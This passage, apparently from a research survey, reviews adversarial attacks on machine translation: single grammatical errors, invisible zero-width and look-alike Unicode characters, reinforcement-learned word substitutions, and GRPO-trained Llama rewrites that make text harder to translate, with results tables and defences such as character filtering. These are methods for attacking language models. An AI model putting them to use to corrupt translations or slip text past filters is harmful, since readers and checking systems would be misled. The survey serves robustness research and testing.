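Grammar errors do even less damage. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) put one error into each sentence of European Parliament speeches: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a noun wrongly made singular or plural. For English to Spanish, the errors lowered the scores of four translation models by 0.7 to 1.4 COMET points, from about 78.

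To find out why the loss was so small, Issam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors of each encoder layer to tell whether a word was grammatically wrong. The classifier generally improved over the first half of the layers and then stopped improving. Meanwhile, the vector of the wrong word mostly moved closer to the vector that the correct word would have had. They infer that the encoder first detects the error and then corrects it. Some of this convergence would happen anyway, because the two words share a context and each layer mixes in more of it. But after extra training on sentences with such errors, the vectors came much closer than before, and the loss fell to between 0.01 and 0.3 points.

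Breaking grammatical agreement is therefore a poor way to attack a translation model, because it makes the reader suspicious and barely affects the output. The experiments covered only models with a separate encoder, but Issam and colleagues expect language models to behave similarly.

### Characters that nobody can see

Some edits to text are invisible to the reader. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width, which a computer stores like any others. *Fall of Giants* identified 24 that an attacker could use. If the attacker puts a zero-width space in the middle of "bank", the reader still sees "bank", but the translation system receives five characters instead of four. Replacing the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same also changes the input without changing what the reader sees.

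Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues developed attacks of this kind in *Bad Characters* (2021) and reported that three insertions were enough to break most of the models they tested. The attacks also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which uses the technique against fact-checking software, explains that the characters are outside the model's vocabulary, so the model receives an "unknown" symbol or the wrong word pieces. *Fall of Giants* (2021) introduced a separate attack that uses only zero-width characters, and *Invisible Threats* (2023) reports that this attack made Google Translate produce wrong results.

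Changes to text are usually visible, but these attacks are an exception. They do better than most adversarial images on concealment, naturalness and content.

Attacks that use invisible or look-alike characters are also easier to stop. Invisible characters exploit the step that prepares the text more than the network that translates it. A program can delete zero-width characters and convert look-alikes to ordinary letters before the text reaches the model, as Boucher and colleagues recommend. The filter needs care because Persian, for example, uses a zero-width character in ordinary spelling. Images can't be cleaned this way, because a pixel value of 101 is as legitimate as one of 100.

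### Learning which words to change

An attacker can also train a program to make edits that preserve the meaning. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The program goes through a sentence from left to right and decides whether to replace each word piece with a near neighbour. A second network judges whether the altered sentence still matches the original's translation. The program earns a small reward at each step for passing this check, and a larger one at the end for lowering the BLEU score. Neither reward directly measures fluency.

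For a Chinese-to-English transformer, the learned program's edits lowered BLEU from 44.1 to 35.5, and people rated how well the altered sentences kept their meaning at 3.8 out of 5. Gradient-guided search did just as well when it changed 20% of the word pieces, with a BLEU score of 35.5 and a rating of 3.9. When it changed 40%, BLEU fell to 28.2, but the rating fell to 2.9. The learned program was faster, and after about 30 hours of training on one graphics card, it needed neither gradients nor reference translations. A program trained against an older recurrent translator lowered the transformer's BLEU to 33.1, further than the program trained against the transformer itself.

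One of its examples starts from a sentence about 40 million French voters who will choose the seventh president of the Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. The program wrote "fifth" and "seventh" with digits, replaced one Chinese measure word for people with another, and added a suffix to the word for "nationwide". Only the suffix reads oddly. In the resulting translation, voters elect "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France". Gradient-guided search changed the meaning of the same source sentence by reducing the candidates from 16 to 6 and replacing the president with a foreign minister, so much of the change in its translation was correct.

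Zou and colleagues did not ask people about fluency separately. They trained the translator further on altered sentences paired with the original translations. Its BLEU score rose by 4.8 points on altered text and fell by only 0.5 on clean text, which suggests that most of the original translations were still correct for the altered sentences.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Language models made it possible to give up editing and write a new sentence. Zogaj and colleagues trained their rewriting model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several rewrites of the same text, each rewrite gets a score, and training makes the better ones in the group more likely. The score is

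difficulty + 0.8 · meaning + 0.5 · acceptability + 0.4 · length + 0.2 · grammar

The difficulty term is five times the fall in predicted translation quality, up to a limit of 2. Two terms reward good English, one using a classifier's estimate of whether the text is acceptable and the other using a grammar checker's error count. The meaning term is +0.5 if the rewrite is similar enough to the original and −0.5 if it isn't, so losing the meaning lowers the total by 0.8 points, which an extra fall of 0.16 in translation quality would offset. On the training texts, predicted quality fell by 0.15 on average, from 0.63 to 0.48, so the penalty was about as large as the gain. On the previous year's test texts, which the model had not seen in training, quality fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

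The grammar checker found 1.4 errors per text in the rewrites, compared with 3.5 in the originals. A language model acting as judge also rated the rewrites more natural, but people disagreed. The ten German speakers who rated the translations also rated three English versions of each of the 50 texts.

| Version | Grammar | Naturalness | German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
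| Rewritten before training | 74.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| Rewritten after training | 67.1 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

Llama had the same instructions before and after training, which were to make the text harder to translate. Before training, its rewrites were no harder to translate. After training, translation quality fell by about 15 points and naturalness by 7. Poor English doesn't seem to explain the drop in translation quality, because the rewrites with the worst translations were not consistently the least natural or grammatical. The trained model more often used idioms such as "low key", "real deal" and "dead set", which a translator may render word for word.

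Zogaj and colleagues also tried rewarding a low score from the difficulty estimator Sentinel. The score fell, but the rewrites had only become much more complex to read, and their translations did not get worse. Kalikman and colleagues had more success with Sentinel, though their text lost more fluency. One version of their search could only exchange whole English words. The other could combine word pieces freely, then ran a second phase to repair the text by lowering its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it.

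A trace of the two-phase search shows how a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report became an insult to Marta. The first phase ends in gibberish about a "bone sensitive shopping duo". The second phase replaces the duo with a shop clerk who insults somebody at the supermarket, then with an old woman, and finally with the odd old man in the finished sentence. Each step makes the sentence more predictable, but no term in the objective favors a return to the subject of Iraq.

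The table compares both searches with a simple alternative, asking a language model to replace two words. The xCOMET quality score ranges from 0 to 1, and the last three columns show human ratings from 1 to 5.

| Version | Perplexity | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Two words replaced on request | 119 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
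| Whole-word search | 225 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Two-phase search | 69 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The two-phase texts are as fluent as the originals when measured by perplexity, but people found them the least grammatical of all. The search selected for low perplexity, so a low score is weak evidence that the text reads naturally.

A translation model can use context to repair a typo such as "tommorow", but the same reliance on context can make it discard a correctly spelled word that doesn't fit. In one text, a product came with a "lifetime manufacturer joist" instead of a warranty, and NLLB left out "joist". In another, NLLB dropped a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before the edit. The edits affected Gemini too, and they lowered the xCOMET score of TranslateGemma, an open language model from Google, by 0.09.

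### Whether a harder sentence is an adversarial example

Both groups wanted harder tests for translation systems, and a sentence about Marta serves that purpose as well as one about Iraq. But in a standard adversarial example, the model is right about one input and wrong about another that is nearly the same, so the small change must have caused the failure. The sentence about Marta has almost nothing in common with its original. If a system mistranslates it, the error is real, but it shows only that the sentence is difficult, as many unaltered sentences are.

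Altered sentences may also be hard for people to translate. If a good human translator would struggle with a sentence too, a poor machine translation of it doesn't reveal a weakness specific to the machine. Neither study had professionals translate the rewrites, which would show whether people find them easier than the machine does. The Chinese sentence with digits for "fifth" and "seventh" doesn't need a new translation, because the human translation of the original is still correct.
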